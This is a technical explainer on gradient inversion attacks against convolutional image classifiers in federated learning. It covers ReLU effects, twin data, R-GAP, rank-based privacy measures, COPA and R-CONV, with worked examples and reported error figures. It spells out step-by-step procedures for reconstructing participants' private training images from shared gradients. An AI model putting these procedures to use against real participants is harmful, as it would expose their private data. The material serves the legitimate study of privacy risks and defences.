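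The same loss occurs where the convolutions meet the fully connected head, because the division recovers ReLU outputs there, in which negative values have already been set to zero. *ARES* (2026), which presents an attack that reconstructs data from recovered activations, notes that these zeros discard measurements that could have helped the reconstruction.

### What the attacker gains

When ReLU passes back a zero for an input, it also removes that input from the unit's gradient, which is summed over the batch. Suppose a fully connected layer has a batch of eight, and each input activates a unit independently half the time. The probability that exactly one input activates a given unit is then 8/2⁸, or 1 in 32. In a layer of 1,000 units, about 31 rows of the weight gradient would each contain a single input, and dividing such a row by the unit's bias gradient recovers that input exactly. With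 a batch of 20, the probability drops to about 1 in 52,000.

The zeros also show which units an input activated. Pan and colleagues use the rule that a non-zero weight gradient proves the unit was on. For a single input to a fully connected network, the attacker can use this rule to recover the activation pattern, and once the pattern is known, the ReLUs no longer make the equations non-linear. In a batch, a non-zero gradient proves only that at least one input activated the unit. In a convolution, it proves only that the filter was on at one or more positions, so even for a single image the gradient does not show at which positions the filter was on.

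ReLU's zeros help some attacks and hinder others. *SPEAR* reports results for both kinds on batches of ImageNet pictures sent through fully connected networks. An older attack, CI-Net, averaged 38 dB with sigmoid activations, which produce no zeros, but under 16 dB with ReLU. The paper's own attack exploits the zeros and averaged 124 dB with ReLU, which means its reconstructions were exact up to rounding.

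### Filters that are active at only one position

A second filter in the 3×3 example has rows (0, 0) and (−1, 1). Its pre-activations are 3, −2, −1 and −1, so only the top-left position is active. If g is 2 at every position, the weight gradient is (2, 4, 0, 6) and the bias gradient is 2. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (1, 2, 0, 3), the top-left patch. Weight sharing would otherwise mix in the other patches, but the ReLU zeros their contributions. The patch's location is still unknown.

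A third filter, with all four weights equal to −1, has negative pre-activations everywhere, so its gradient is zero. This tells the attacker that no patch has a negative sum, which they already knew because pixel values are never negative. In general, a filter leaks a patch if that patch is the only position in the batch where the filter is on. If the filter is never on, the attacker learns at most a set of inequalities.

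The attacker cannot easily tell a single patch from a mixture. Checking whether the result activates the filter doesn't help, because the layer is linear before the ReLU, so any average of patches that activate a filter also activates it. For example, the first filter's gradient yields the average of two patches, (2, 1.5, 0.5, 1.5), which has a pre-activation of 1.5.

Isolated patches should be rare in the first layer. If a filter has 256 positions, each independently on half the time, the chance that exactly one is on is about 10⁻⁷⁵. For a filter that is on at an average of one position in 256, the chance is 37%. These figures are rough because overlapping patches are not independent. The 50% that Rhu and colleagues measured is also an average over filters, and some filters may respond much less often. Later layers have fewer positions and more zeros. With 16 positions, each on 10% of the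 time, a filter is on at exactly one of them in about a third of images. But the patch the attacker recovers there comes from the layer's input, so it contains features computed by earlier layers instead of pixels.

### The same inner product in every layer

ReLU also affects the gradient because multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. Consider a network without biases that uses a single score to sort images into two classes, with the label y equal to 1 or −1. The margin μ is y times the score, so it is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with the network's confidence. The logistic loss is L = log(1 + e^(−μ)), and its slope with respect to the margin is L′(μ) = −1/(1 + e^μ).

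Multiply all the weights of one layer by c. The layer's pre-activations grow by the factor c, the ReLU preserves the factor, and so does every later layer. The margin becomes cμ. There are two ways to compute how fast the loss changes as c moves away from 1. Each weight W_jk changes at the rate W_jk, so the loss changes at the rate

⟨W, ∇W⟩ = the sum over all weights of W_jk ∂L/∂W_jk,

which is the inner product of the layer's weights and their gradient. The margin changes at the rate μ, so the loss also changes at the rate μL′(μ). The two must be equal, and the argument works for any layer, so

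⟨W_1, ∇W_1⟩ = ⟨W_2, ∇W_2⟩ = … = μL′(μ),

where W_1, W_2 and so on are now the weight tables of successive layers. Zhu and Blaschko obtained this identity from the backpropagation formulas. It holds for convolutions too, because multiplying a kernel by c multiplies all its copies, and for maximum and average pooling, which preserve the factor. It generally fails for a layer that a skip connection bypasses, as in a ResNet, since the bypassing values do not grow with the layer's weights.

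The attacker knows the weights and the gradient, so they can compute the product of the margin and the loss slope from any layer by taking the inner product of that layer's gradient and weights. For example, suppose the first layer's weight matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the last layer's weights are (1, 1), the label is 1 and the input is (1, 2). The pre-activations are 3 and −1, the ReLU outputs are 3 and 0, and the margin is 3. The loss slope is −0.0474, so the product is −0.142. The last layer's gradient is (−0.142, 0), and its inner product with (1, 1) is −0.142. The first layer's gradient has rows (−0.0474, −0.0949) and (0, 0), and its inner product with the first layer's weights is also −0.142.

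### Twin inputs

The product does not always determine the margin. If the prediction is wrong, the margin is negative, the product is positive, and only one margin fits. If the prediction is correct, the margin is positive. As it grows, the product falls from 0 to about −0.28 at a margin of 1.28, then rises back towards 0, so every positive margin except 1.28 has the same product as one other. In the example, a margin of 0.343 also gives −0.142.

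This ambiguity extends to the input. Multiplying the input by t = μ̃/μ, where μ̃ is the second margin, switches no unit on or off, because t is positive and there are no biases. It multiplies every activation by t, so the margin becomes μ̃. The product of margin and slope is the same at both margins, so the slope at μ̃ is the old slope divided by t. Each entry of the gradient is the slope times one activation times factors that depend only on the weights and the masks. The t in the activation cancels the t in the slope, so the gradient stays exactly the same.

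Zhu and Blaschko call the scaled copy twin data. In the example, t is about 0.114 and the input (0.114, 0.228) produces the same gradient as (1, 2), so no attack can tell the two apart from the gradient alone. For a confident correct prediction, the twin is a much darker version of the image, or a lower-contrast one if the network first centres the pixel values around zero. The twin gives little privacy, since an attacker who finds it can brighten it. Twins do cause problems for gradient matching, which may settle on the faint copy, where small errors are easy to see.

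Exact twins exist only under special conditions. Biases do not scale with the input, so a scaled copy generally produces a different gradient. Biases also generally make the inner products differ between layers, although the attacker can still recover μL′(μ) from the last layer by including its bias in the sum. With three or more classes, one number t would have to satisfy several equations at once, which is generally impossible.

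### Other activation functions

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. The sigmoid turns a number z into 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which lies between 0 and 1. GELU, common in transformers, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, which gives a smooth curve close to ReLU's.

| Activation | Exact zeros in the signal | Can the attacker recover z from the output? | Can the attacker recover the slope from the output? | Equal inner products in all layers |
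|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Wherever z is negative | Only where the output is positive | Yes | Yes |
| Leaky ReLU | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sigmoid | None | Yes, but imprecisely near 0 and 1 | Yes | No |
| GELU | Only at one value of z | Not where the output is negative | Not where the output is negative | No |

The column on slopes matters because backpropagation needs only the slope. Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* that for most common activations, the output determines the slope. When a ReLU outputs zero, we can't recover z from the output, but we know the slope is zero.

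Leaky ReLU restores all the equations the attacker lost and preserves the equal inner products and the twins. It also mixes the patches again. With a slope of 0.1 for negative inputs, the second filter in the 3×3 example would have signals of 2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the division would return (1.15, 1.85, 0.46, 2.46) instead of the exact patch (1, 2, 0, 3).

A sigmoid is also invertible, but it is nearly flat for large positive and negative inputs, so a small error in the output becomes a large error in z. Zhu and Blaschko tested the sigmoid and leaky ReLU in LeNet, a small convolutional network. Their attack, which solves for each layer's input in turn, had a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴ with the sigmoid and 10⁻¹⁰ with leaky ReLU. Gradient matching was more accurate with the sigmoid, with an error of about 4 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 0.05 for leaky ReLU. Changing the activation function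 may therefore stop one attack and help another.

GELU is smooth but not fully invertible. It falls to about −0.17 near z = −0.75 and rises back towards zero as z decreases further, so each negative output above that minimum has two possible values of z, with slopes of opposite sign. Li and colleagues found that training pushes GELU pre-activations below zero much as it does with ReLU. Many signals are then small, but hardly any are exactly zero. Bouros and Liavas note that the exact-recovery guarantees of attacks like *SPEAR* do not directly extend to such activations.

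## Solving for the input one layer at a time

An attacker can use the weight and gradient constraints on a convolution's input only if they know the layer's pre-activations and output signals. The participant sends neither, but the attacker can calculate both once they know the input of the following layer. Zhu and Blaschko's R-GAP (recursive gradient attack on privacy) therefore starts at the last layer and works back to the image, solving a set of equations at each step instead of searching. It was the first attack of this kind to work on convolutional networks.

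### From the loss back to the image

Suppose the participant computed the gradient from one image and the network sorts images into two classes, using the margin μ and logistic loss L defined earlier. The attack has five steps.

1. The attacker takes the inner product of the last layer's weights and gradient, which equals μL′(μ), and solves for μ. If two margins fit, the attacker tries both.
2. The last layer's gradient is its input multiplied by one number, yL′(μ). The attacker now knows this number and divides by it to get the input.
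3. That input is the output of the previous layer's activation function. The attacker inverts the function to get the pre-activations z and its slopes, then computes the previous layer's output signals by backpropagation.
4. For that layer, the attacker writes down the weight constraints, Tx = z, where T is the large table of shifted kernels. Below them go the gradient constraints, Sx = ∇W, where S is a table of output signals and ∇W is written as one long list.
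5. The attacker solves both sets together for x, then repeats steps 3 to 5 until x is the image.

The attacker can often read the label from the last layer too. L′(μ) is always negative, so if the activation never outputs a negative number, the gradient has the opposite sign to y.

Step 5 uses the pseudoinverse, a standard way to solve a system that may have too many equations, too few, or slight inconsistencies. It returns the x that fits the equations most closely or, if many fit equally well, the one whose entries have the smallest sum of squares.

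For example, suppose one kernel (1, −1) is applied to three pixels (3, 1, 2), giving pre-activations of 2 and −1. A leaky ReLU that halves negative numbers turns these into 2 and −0.5. The last layer has weights (1, 2), so the score is 1. The correct label is −1, so the margin is −1 and L′(μ) is −0.731. The participant sends a last-layer gradient of (1.462, −0.366) and a kernel gradient of (2.924, 2.193).

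An attacker who knows the label finds that the last layer's inner product is 0.731. This is positive, so only a margin of −1 fits. Dividing the last layer's gradient by 0.731 gives (2, −0.5), and undoing the leaky ReLU gives pre-activations of 2 and −1, with slopes of 1 and 0.5. The signals are 0.731 × 1 × 1 and 0.731 × 2 × 0.5, so both are 0.731. The equations for the three pixels are

x_1 − x_2 = 2

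x_2 − x_3 = −1

0.731 x_1 + 0.731 x_2 = 2.924

0.731 x_2 + 0.731 x_3 = 2.193

and their only solution is (3, 1, 2).

An ordinary ReLU would output 2 and 0. The attacker cannot recover the second pre-activation from the zero, and so loses the second equation. The signal at the second position is also zero, so the last two equations reduce to x_1 = 3 and x_2 = 1. No equation then contains the third pixel, and the pseudoinverse sets it to 0 instead of its true value, 2. R-GAP therefore needs an invertible activation to keep every weight constraint, a limitation that Eltaras and colleagues later addressed with R-CONV.

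### Does a layer have enough equations?

A layer with |x| input values, |W| weights and |z| outputs supplies |W| gradient constraints and, if its activation is invertible, |z| weight constraints. Early convolutions usually have few weights and many outputs, so most of their constraints are weight constraints. Later layers tend to have more weights and fewer outputs.

Earlier layers can also restrict a layer's input. Suppose a layer takes inputs x_1 and x_2 and outputs x_1, x_2 and x_1 + x_2. The third output is always the sum of the first two, which gives an extra equation for the next layer's input. Zhu and Blaschko call such equations virtual constraints. If an activation σ follows the layer, the equation applies to the values before activation, so it becomes σ⁻¹(a_3) = σ⁻¹(a_1) + σ⁻¹(a_2), where a is the next layer's input. This equation is no longer linear, so R-GAP leaves it out. Gradient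 matching uses virtual constraints automatically, because it runs every candidate image through the whole network.

Zhu and Blaschko combine the counts in a rank analysis index for each layer,

|x| − |W| − |z| − |V|,

where |V| is the number of virtual constraints. They estimate |V| by adding up, over all earlier layers,

max(|z| − |x|, 0) − max(|x| − |z| − |W|, 0).

The first term counts how many more outputs than inputs a layer has, and the second subtracts any shortage of equations in that layer. A positive index means that the input has more unknowns than equations, so complete recovery is impossible. If the index is negative, complete recovery is possible if enough of the equations are independent. The layer with the largest index determines the network's score.

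Zhu and Blaschko tested the index on CIFAR-10 with five small networks, all with stride 1 and no padding. They attacked the networks with DLG (deep leakage from gradients), an early form of gradient matching. The layer sizes come from their diagrams.

| Convolutions | Parameters | Layer with the largest index | Index | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 filters of 4×4 | 3,556 | First | −484 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
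| 3 filters of 4×4 | 2,667 | First | 405 | 0.056 |
| 3 filters of 4×4, then a wide fully connected layer | 1.26 million | First | 405 | 0.063 |
| 4 filters of 3×3, then 4 of 3×3 | 3,388 | Second | −208 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 filters of 5×5, then 4 of 4×4 | 3,056 | Second | 316 | 0.013 |

The fourth network shows why virtual constraints matter. Its first convolution turns 3,072 pixel values into 3,600 outputs, which gives 528 virtual constraints. The second convolution has 144 weights and 3,136 outputs, so its index is 3,600 − 144 − 3,136 − 528 = −208. Without the virtual constraints the index would be 320, yet DLG recovered images barely distinguishable from the originals.

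The second and third networks have the same first layer. The third has over 400 times as many parameters, but its reconstructions were no better, because later layers receive only the first layer's outputs. If two images satisfy the same weight and gradient constraints in the first layer, they have the same pre-activations there. Every later value and every signal is then also the same, which makes their gradients identical throughout the network. When the first layer has too few equations, no attack can identify the image from the gradient alone, although assumptions about what photographs look like may still help.

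Five small networks with four different index values are weak evidence that the index works as a finely graded scale. But its sign did separate the nearly perfect reconstructions from the flawed ones.

Skip connections change the number of equations available to the attacker. Suppose a two-layer block adds its input x_1 to the second layer's result, giving the output f = W_2x_2 + x_1, where x_2 is the second layer's input. An attacker who has recovered x_2 can subtract W_2x_2 from f to get x_1. Zhu and Blaschko show that, for a block without activation functions, the attacker has enough equations if f and W_2 together have at least as many entries as x_1, however small x_2 is. This is always true when f and x_1 are the same size. A narrow layer inside such a block therefore gives little protection, which is why Zhu and Blaschko also tried removing skip connections as a defence.

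### The count for LeNet

The version of LeNet used to test DLG has three convolutional layers, each with 12 filters of size 5×5 and a padding of 2. Their strides are 2, 2 and 1, so a 32×32 image shrinks to 16×16, then to 8×8, and stays that size. The first layer has 900 weights, as counted earlier, and the other two have 5 × 5 × 12 × 12 = 3,600 each.

| Layer | Unknown inputs | Weight constraints | Gradient constraints | Surplus | Surplus if ReLU zeroes half the outputs |
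|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,072 | 3,072 | 900 | 900 | −636 |
| 2 | 3,072 | 768 | 3,600 | 1,296 | 912 |
| 3 | 768 | 768 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,216 |

No layer has more outputs than inputs, so there are no virtual constraints to add. With an invertible activation such as the sigmoid in DLG's version, every layer has enough equations.

With ReLU, the deeper layers have so many gradient constraints that they can lose half their weight constraints and still have enough to determine their input. The first layer, however, has too few constraints once more than 29% of its outputs are zero, and in AlexNet's first layer about 50% are zero.

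This shortage affects gradient matching as well as R-GAP. An attacker can change the image slightly in at least 636 independent directions without changing any active output, switching on any inactive one or violating any gradient constraint, and the resulting images all have exactly the same gradient. The inequalities from the zeros limit the size of these changes, so some of the alternatives may look much like the original.

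### How many filters are enough

Qian, Nassar and Hansen (2020), in *Minimal Model Structure Analysis for Input Reconstruction in Federated Learning*, turned the count of weight constraints into a rule for the number of filters. Let the input be d pixels wide with C channels, and the output d′ pixels wide. F filters produce F(d′)² outputs for Cd² unknowns, so the attacker needs

F ≥ (d/d′)²C.

For LeNet's first layer, this is (32/16)² × 3 = 12, exactly the number of filters it has. This matches the table, which lists 3,072 weight constraints for the layer's 3,072 unknowns.

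Qian and colleagues tested the rule on a convolution with the same kernel size, padding and stride, followed by a fully connected layer. Their attack first recovered the convolution's output by dividing gradients in the fully connected layer. It then searched for an image that produced this output. The mean absolute error was 2.4 with one filter, 0.21 with five and 0.04 with 11. With 12 filters, it fell to 0.00019.

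The threshold is sharp because the search used only the convolution's output. An attacker who also used the kernel's gradient would have 75 more equations for each filter. Ten filters would then give 3,310 equations, enough for the 3,072 unknowns. If ReLU zeroed half the outputs, the attacker would need at least 16 filters.

Qian and colleagues extend the rule to deeper networks by applying it to each convolution in turn. By this rule, LeNet's second layer would need (16/8)² × 12 = 48 filters, four times as many as it has. R-GAP still recovered images from LeNet almost exactly, because the layer's 3,600 gradient constraints make up for the missing weight constraints. The rule therefore describes what an attacker needs when using weight constraints alone, and an attacker who also uses gradient constraints may still recover images from a network with fewer filters than the rule requires.

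### Equations that repeat one another

Counting equations is reliable only if the equations are independent. In the three-pixel example, the attacker has four equations for three pixels, but one is redundant because adding the two weight constraints gives x_1 − x_3 = 1, and so does subtracting one gradient constraint from the other.

Every convolution has redundancies of this kind. With U for the table of patches, Δ for the output signals and W for the small table of filters, the gradient is ∇W = ΔUᵀ and the pre-activations are Z = WU. Multiplying the gradient by Wᵀ gives

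∇W Wᵀ = ΔUᵀWᵀ = ΔZᵀ.

An attacker who has used the weight constraints already knows Z and Δ, and can calculate the right-hand side without the gradient. With F filters, the right-hand side contains F² numbers. If the filters are independent of one another, F² of the gradient constraints therefore add nothing new.

The ranks Chen and Campbell report fit this formula exactly. One of their layers applies six 4×4 filters to a colour image with stride 2 and no padding. It has 1,350 weight constraints and 288 gradient constraints, 1,638 in total, but its rank is 1,602, which is lower by 36, or 6². The rank is also F² below the number of constraints in every other layer they found to be short of equations.

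Subtracting these duplicates does not change the sign of any index for the five networks in the CIFAR-10 test. LeNet's first layer loses 144 equations and still has 756 more than it needs. With ReLU, most of the duplicates disappear because the attacker no longer knows all of Z, but at least 12 duplicates remain.

The duplicates do matter in another of Zhu and Blaschko's experiments, which compared R-GAP and DLG on CNN6, a network with six convolutions, and CNN6-d, a variant with 20 filters in the second convolution instead of 36. Both networks had random weights and used leaky ReLU activations in every layer except the last, which used a sigmoid. DLG received the correct labels. The table gives the mean squared errors.

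| Network and images | R-GAP | DLG | Less noisy of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN6, CIFAR-10 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.0069 |
| CNN6-d, CIFAR-10 | 1.4 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| CNN6, handwritten digits | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| CNN6-d, handwritten digits | 0.0090 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |

For each image, the last column uses whichever of the two attacks' results changed less when each pixel was averaged with its neighbours. An attacker can make this choice without seeing the original. R-GAP was also orders of magnitude faster than DLG.

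Zhu and Blaschko describe CNN6-d as having too few equations unless virtual constraints are included. With one pixel of padding, the narrowed layer has 3,072 unknowns and 3,440 equations, of which 1,280 are weight constraints and 2,160 are gradient constraints. The layer is still 32 equations short, despite an apparent surplus of 368, because 20² = 400 of the equations are duplicates.

The first layer has 576 gradient constraints, more than enough to supply what is missing, but R-GAP must solve for the second layer's input before it can use them. DLG matches the gradients of all layers at once, which explains why narrowing the layer hardly affected it on CIFAR-10. R-GAP's small initial error can also grow, because inverting a leaky ReLU magnifies errors in negative values, and R-GAP then treats the results as exact pre-activations when it solves the first layer.

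Zeros from ReLU can also make the equations cover the input unevenly, leaving some pixels undetermined even when there are more equations than pixels. In the 3×3 example, suppose the layer uses two filters, one with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the other with rows (0, 0) and (−1, 1). Together they have three active outputs and eight kernel weights, which give 11 equations for nine pixels. Only seven of the equations are independent, and none of the 11 includes pixel 3 or 7, because neither filter is active at a position that includes them.

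### Choosing among many solutions

When many inputs satisfy a layer's equations, the pseudoinverse returns the one with the smallest norm, but there is no particular reason to expect that one to be right. It can also return a value that the previous activation could not have produced. For example, tanh outputs only numbers between −1 and 1, so an estimate of 1.3 cannot be inverted and the recursion cannot continue.

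*Understanding Training-Data Leakage from Gradients in Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Chen and Campbell, 2021) replaces the pseudoinverse with a search for the previous layer's pre-activations. Passing these through the activation function always gives an input the layer could have received, and the search adjusts them until that input fits the weight and gradient constraints as closely as possible. The method, COPA (combined optimisation attack), also penalises violations of the virtual constraints, which the paper calls pull-back constraints. These apply when the previous layer has more outputs than inputs and its weight matrix has full rank.

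The penalty made little difference. In one three-layer network where it applied, COPA's errors on two test images were 0.051 and 0.077, compared with 0.048 and 0.058 for R-GAP. In a network where it did not apply, COPA's errors were about 0.19 on both images, and R-GAP's were about 0.05.

In 2022, Chen and Campbell added gradient matching to the linear systems. Their hybrid attack first solves a layer's equations by least squares. It then refines this solution by reducing the angle between the gradients it produces, from that layer to the end of the network, and the observed gradients, with a penalty for noisy images. The search was meant to consider only inputs that satisfy the layer's equations exactly, but this converged too slowly, so they allowed small violations and penalised them.

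They compared the hybrid attack with R-GAP on eight untrained networks and two trained ones, using two images and tanh activations in the convolutions. The hybrid attack had the lower error in six of the ten cases. The gain was largest in the two-layer network whose convolution has 1,602 independent equations for 3,072 pixels, where the error fell from 0.035 to 0.005. In the two networks where every layer had enough independent equations, R-GAP was essentially exact and the hybrid attack was slightly worse, with errors of 0.0008 and 0.002. This fits the idea behind the method, since gradient matching can help choose among solutions only when there is more than one.

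### Measuring rank instead of counting

Chen and Campbell also proposed a measure of how well a network's design protects its data. For a network with d convolutions, it is

c = the sum over layers i of ((d − i + 1)/d) × (r_i − n_i),

where n_i is the number of unknowns in layer i and r_i is the rank of its equations. It is zero if every convolution has enough independent equations, and otherwise negative. A more negative value should mean better protection. The factor in front gives more weight to shortages near the image, because later layers cannot restore what the first layer has lost.

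Unlike Zhu and Blaschko's index, the rank automatically excludes duplicates. But it also leaves out virtual constraints. Chen and Campbell argue that these become redundant if an attacker solves all the layers jointly, and report that including them barely improved reconstructions. Their attack, however, solves one layer at a time, and at each layer it ignores the gradients of earlier layers.

One of their four-layer networks shows the effect this omission can have. Its first convolution expands the image's 3,072 values to 12,544, but its second provides only 3,228 independent equations for them. The shortage of 9,316 equations gives the network a score of −6,211, which should make it by far the safest of the eight. Yet both gradient-matching attacks in the comparison, DLG and the attack of Geiping and colleagues, had lower errors on this network than on any other. Virtual constraints may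 explain this result. The 12,544 values depend on only 3,072 pixels, which gives 9,472 virtual constraints, slightly more than the 9,316 missing equations.

The measure gave a score of zero to the two networks that R-GAP solved exactly and a nonzero score to the six it did not solve exactly. Among those six, the score predicted the size of the error poorly.

### Small errors that grow

Even independent equations can be hard to solve accurately. The equations x_1 + x_2 = 3 and x_1 + 1.01x_2 = 3.01 have the solution (2, 1). If an error changes 3.01 to 3.02, the solution becomes (1, 2). The condition number is the largest factor by which solving the equations can magnify a relative error. In LeNet with sigmoid activations, Zhu and Blaschko measured condition numbers of about 18,000 in the first layer and 6,100 in the second.

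R-GAP is especially prone to this problem because it uses each layer's solution to solve the next. An error near the end of the network passes through every remaining system of equations. The errors also affect the coefficients in the table S, since the attacker calculates the output signals from earlier solutions. Zhu and Blaschko therefore present their index as an upper bound on the privacy risk, not as a prediction of how good a particular reconstruction will be.

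Training can change R-GAP's error without changing the rank of any layer. Chen and Campbell trained their two four-layer networks to distinguish cars from birds, then tested R-GAP on images they had not used for training. Every layer had the same rank as before training, but the error rose about fourfold on one network, from 0.055 to 0.217. It fell from 0.041 to 0.034 on the other, which had overfitted its training data. This small fall may be chance, since they used only two test images.

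## Reconstruction without undoing the ReLU

R-GAP needs invertible activations because its weight constraints require the pre-activations. Gradient constraints require only the output signals, which an attacker can calculate from the slopes, and the slopes remain readable after a ReLU. R-CONV, the 2024 attack by Eltaras and colleagues, therefore drops the weight constraints and solves for a convolution's input using only the kernel's gradient.

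### From the fully connected layer to the pixels

The attack assumes that the participant computed the gradient from a single image and that the convolutions lead into a fully connected layer with a bias. It has five steps.

1. The attacker divides a row of the fully connected layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient. This gives the layer's input, which is the output of the last convolution after the ReLU.
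2. The bias gradient contains the layer's output signals. Multiplying it by the transposed weights gives g, the derivative of the loss with respect to each ReLU output.
3. The attacker sets g to zero wherever the ReLU output is zero. The result is δ, the convolution's output signals.
4. Each kernel weight now gives one equation on the convolution's input, with the signals as coefficients. The attacker solves these equations.
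5. If there is an earlier convolution, the attacker passes the signals back through the kernels to get g for that layer, then repeats steps 3 to 5.

The attack works with any number of classes and any loss because, unlike R-GAP, it doesn't need to solve for the margin. If the network ends in several fully connected layers, the attacker can start at the first of them and ignore the rest.

In the three-pixel example, the kernel (1, −1) with an ordinary ReLU left the third pixel undetermined. Suppose the layer also has a second kernel, (−1, 1). For the pixels (3, 1, 2), the first kernel's pre-activations are 2 and −1 and the second's are −2 and 1, so the ReLU outputs are 2, 0, 0 and 1. They enter a fully connected layer with one output, weights (2, 1, −1, 4) and an output signal of 0.5. The participant sends:

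- fully connected layer: weight gradient (1, 0, 0, 0.5), bias gradient 0.5
- first kernel: (3, 1)
- second kernel: (2, 4)

Dividing by 0.5 gives the ReLU outputs (2, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying the fully connected weights by 0.5 gives g = (1, 0.5, −0.5, 2), and the two zeros in the outputs reduce this to δ = (1, 0, 0, 2). The equations are

x_1 = 3, x_2 = 1, 2x_2 = 2, 2x_3 = 4,

so the attacker recovers (3, 1, 2) without having known either negative pre-activation. For step 5, the attacker adds up, for each pixel, the signals of the outputs it contributes to, multiplied by the kernel weights in between. This gives 1, −3 and 2.

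The same approach works for any activation function whose output determines its slope. If the output is a, the slope is a(1 − a) for the sigmoid, 1 − a² for tanh and 1 − e^(−a) for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

Eltaras and colleagues name GELU, SiLU and Swish as exceptions. SiLU multiplies z by its sigmoid, and Swish generalises SiLU. As with GELU, a negative output can have two possible slopes. For example, a SiLU output of −0.2 can come from z = −0.55, where the slope is 0.24, or from z = −2.4, where it is −0.10. With n negative outputs, the attacker would have to guess among 2ⁿ combinations of slopes.

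Pooling between the convolutions and the fully connected layer also blocks the attack. A ResNet averages each channel over all positions there, so the division in step 1 returns only the averages. The attacker can calculate g for every position, but can't carry out step 3 because a positive average doesn't show which positions were on. Maximum pooling hides which position supplied the maximum and so received the signal. In their 2025 extension, R-CONV++, Eltaras and colleagues suggest using pooling layers, especially maximum pooling, to make reconstruction harder.

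### How many filters the attack needs

Let the convolution's input have C channels, each H by W values. For filter f, channel c and place k within the kernel, the gradient constraint is

∂L/∂W_fck = δ_f1 x_c(1, k) + δ_f2 x_c(2, k) + … + δ_fP x_c(P, k),

where x_c(p, k) is the value in channel c that lies under place k when the filter is at position p. Only values from channel c appear in this equation, and the coefficients are the same for every channel. The equations therefore split into C separate systems, one for each channel, which all have the same table of coefficients. Each system has HW unknowns and FK² equations, so the attacker needs FK² ≥ HW, or

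F ≥ HW/K².

For a 3×3 image and a 2×2 kernel, this gives 9/4, so the attacker needs three filters, the number Eltaras and colleagues use in their small example. With 5×5 kernels, a 32×32 image requires at least 41 filters and a 224×224 image at least 2,008. The number of channels does not affect these results because it scales the unknowns and equations equally.

The number of weight constraints grows with the image, because a larger image produces more outputs. By the rule of Qian and colleagues, a layer with stride 2 therefore needs 12 filters for a colour image of any size. The number of gradient constraints depends only on the kernel, so it does not grow with the image.

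The formula gives a minimum number of filters, and a stride above 1 can raise it. With stride 2, each kernel weight multiplies only every other pixel in each direction. The pixels fall into four groups, depending on whether their row and column are odd or even, and each kernel weight gives an equation for only one group. A 5×5 kernel has nine weights for one group, six for each of two others and four for the last. In a 32×32 image, each group has 256 pixels, so the group with four weights needs 256/4 = 64 filters rather than the 41 the formula gives. If the stride divides the kernel's width, all the groups have the same number of weights and the formula still holds.

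Splitting the system by channel saves a lot of computation, though it adds no information. If a deep layer receives 64 channels of 4×4 values, the attacker solves for 16 unknowns at a time instead of 1,024. The time to solve a general linear system grows roughly with the cube of its size, and the attacker prepares the shared coefficient table only once.

### Where the ReLU still causes losses

A zero output removes an entire weight constraint, but it removes only one term from each of the filter's gradient constraints, which remain usable. Even a filter that is on at just one position gives K² equations for each channel, although another filter on only at that position would repeat them.

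If a filter is off at every position, its gradient is zero and the attacker loses its K² equations for each channel. This may be common in a first layer. Pixel values are never negative, so unless the network first centres them around zero, a filter whose weights have a clearly negative sum will be off almost everywhere.

The attacker also cannot recover a pixel that lies under no active output, since it appears in none of the equations. The three filters applied earlier to the 3×3 image show both problems. They have 12 weights, which is enough for nine pixels by the formula, but the filter whose weights are all −1 is off everywhere, so only eight equations remain. The second filter's equations give pixels 1, 2, 4 and 5 directly, and the first filter's then give pixels 6, 8 and 9. As before, pixels 3 and 7 appear in none of the eight equations.

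Uncovered values become more likely as a layer's outputs become sparser. With three 3×3 filters on a 4×4 map with one pixel of padding, each corner value contributes to 12 outputs, four per filter. If each output is on half the time, independently of the others, all 12 are off in about one in 4,000 images. If each is on 10% of the time, all 12 are off in 28% of images.

### Weight constraints in the early layers

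In a typical image network, the maps shrink and the number of channels grows with depth, which suits R-CONV. With 3×3 kernels and stride 1, a 4×4 map needs only two filters. But the layers near the image have large maps and few filters, and Eltaras and colleagues conclude in the 2025 extension that gradient constraints alone are impractical in those layers.

The hybrid method of Eltaras and colleagues uses gradient constraints in the late convolutions and weight constraints in the early ones. The weight constraints again require all the pre-activations, so the early layers need an invertible activation function. The extension therefore gives up R-CONV's main advantage in the layers where ReLU causes the greatest shortage of constraints. They acknowledge that their methods for larger images and for batches work only with fully invertible activations.

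They tested the hybrid on ImageNet pictures using LeNet-ex, a version of LeNet with more filters. They used weight constraints for the first two convolutions and gradient constraints for the last two. They describe the reconstructions as near-perfect at 64×64 pixels, somewhat degraded at 112×112, and better than R-GAP's at both sizes. They show sample pictures but give no error measurements for this test.

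It is unclear why R-GAP did worse. The paper describes R-GAP as using only weight constraints, but Zhu and Blaschko designed it to use both weight and gradient constraints. If the comparison used the published version, R-GAP had every equation the hybrid had, so the difference must come from numerical error. If it used a version without gradient constraints, the test does not show that the hybrid is better than the published R-GAP.

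### The measured errors

Eltaras and colleagues compared R-CONV with DLG and R-GAP on 32×32 colour photographs and handwritten digits, using an ordinary desktop processor. LeNet-O is LeNet with fewer filters. CNN6-O is the six-convolution network CNN6 with three filters in its last convolution instead of 128.

| Attack | Network | Images | Mean squared error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-CONV | LeNet-O | CIFAR-100 and digits | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.3 s |
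| DLG | LeNet | CIFAR-100 and digits | 0.0933 | 60.7 s |
| R-CONV | CNN6-O | CIFAR-10 | 2.88 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 s |
| R-GAP | CNN6 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0056 | 232 s |

These are averages over the sample images shown in the paper, which does not state how many images they cover or which activation functions the networks used. In Zhu and Blaschko's LeNet test, DLG's error with the sigmoid was lower than R-CONV's error here. DLG's average of 0.0933 therefore probably includes ReLU networks, on which Eltaras and colleagues found that its reconstructions were much worse, or runs that failed for other reasons.

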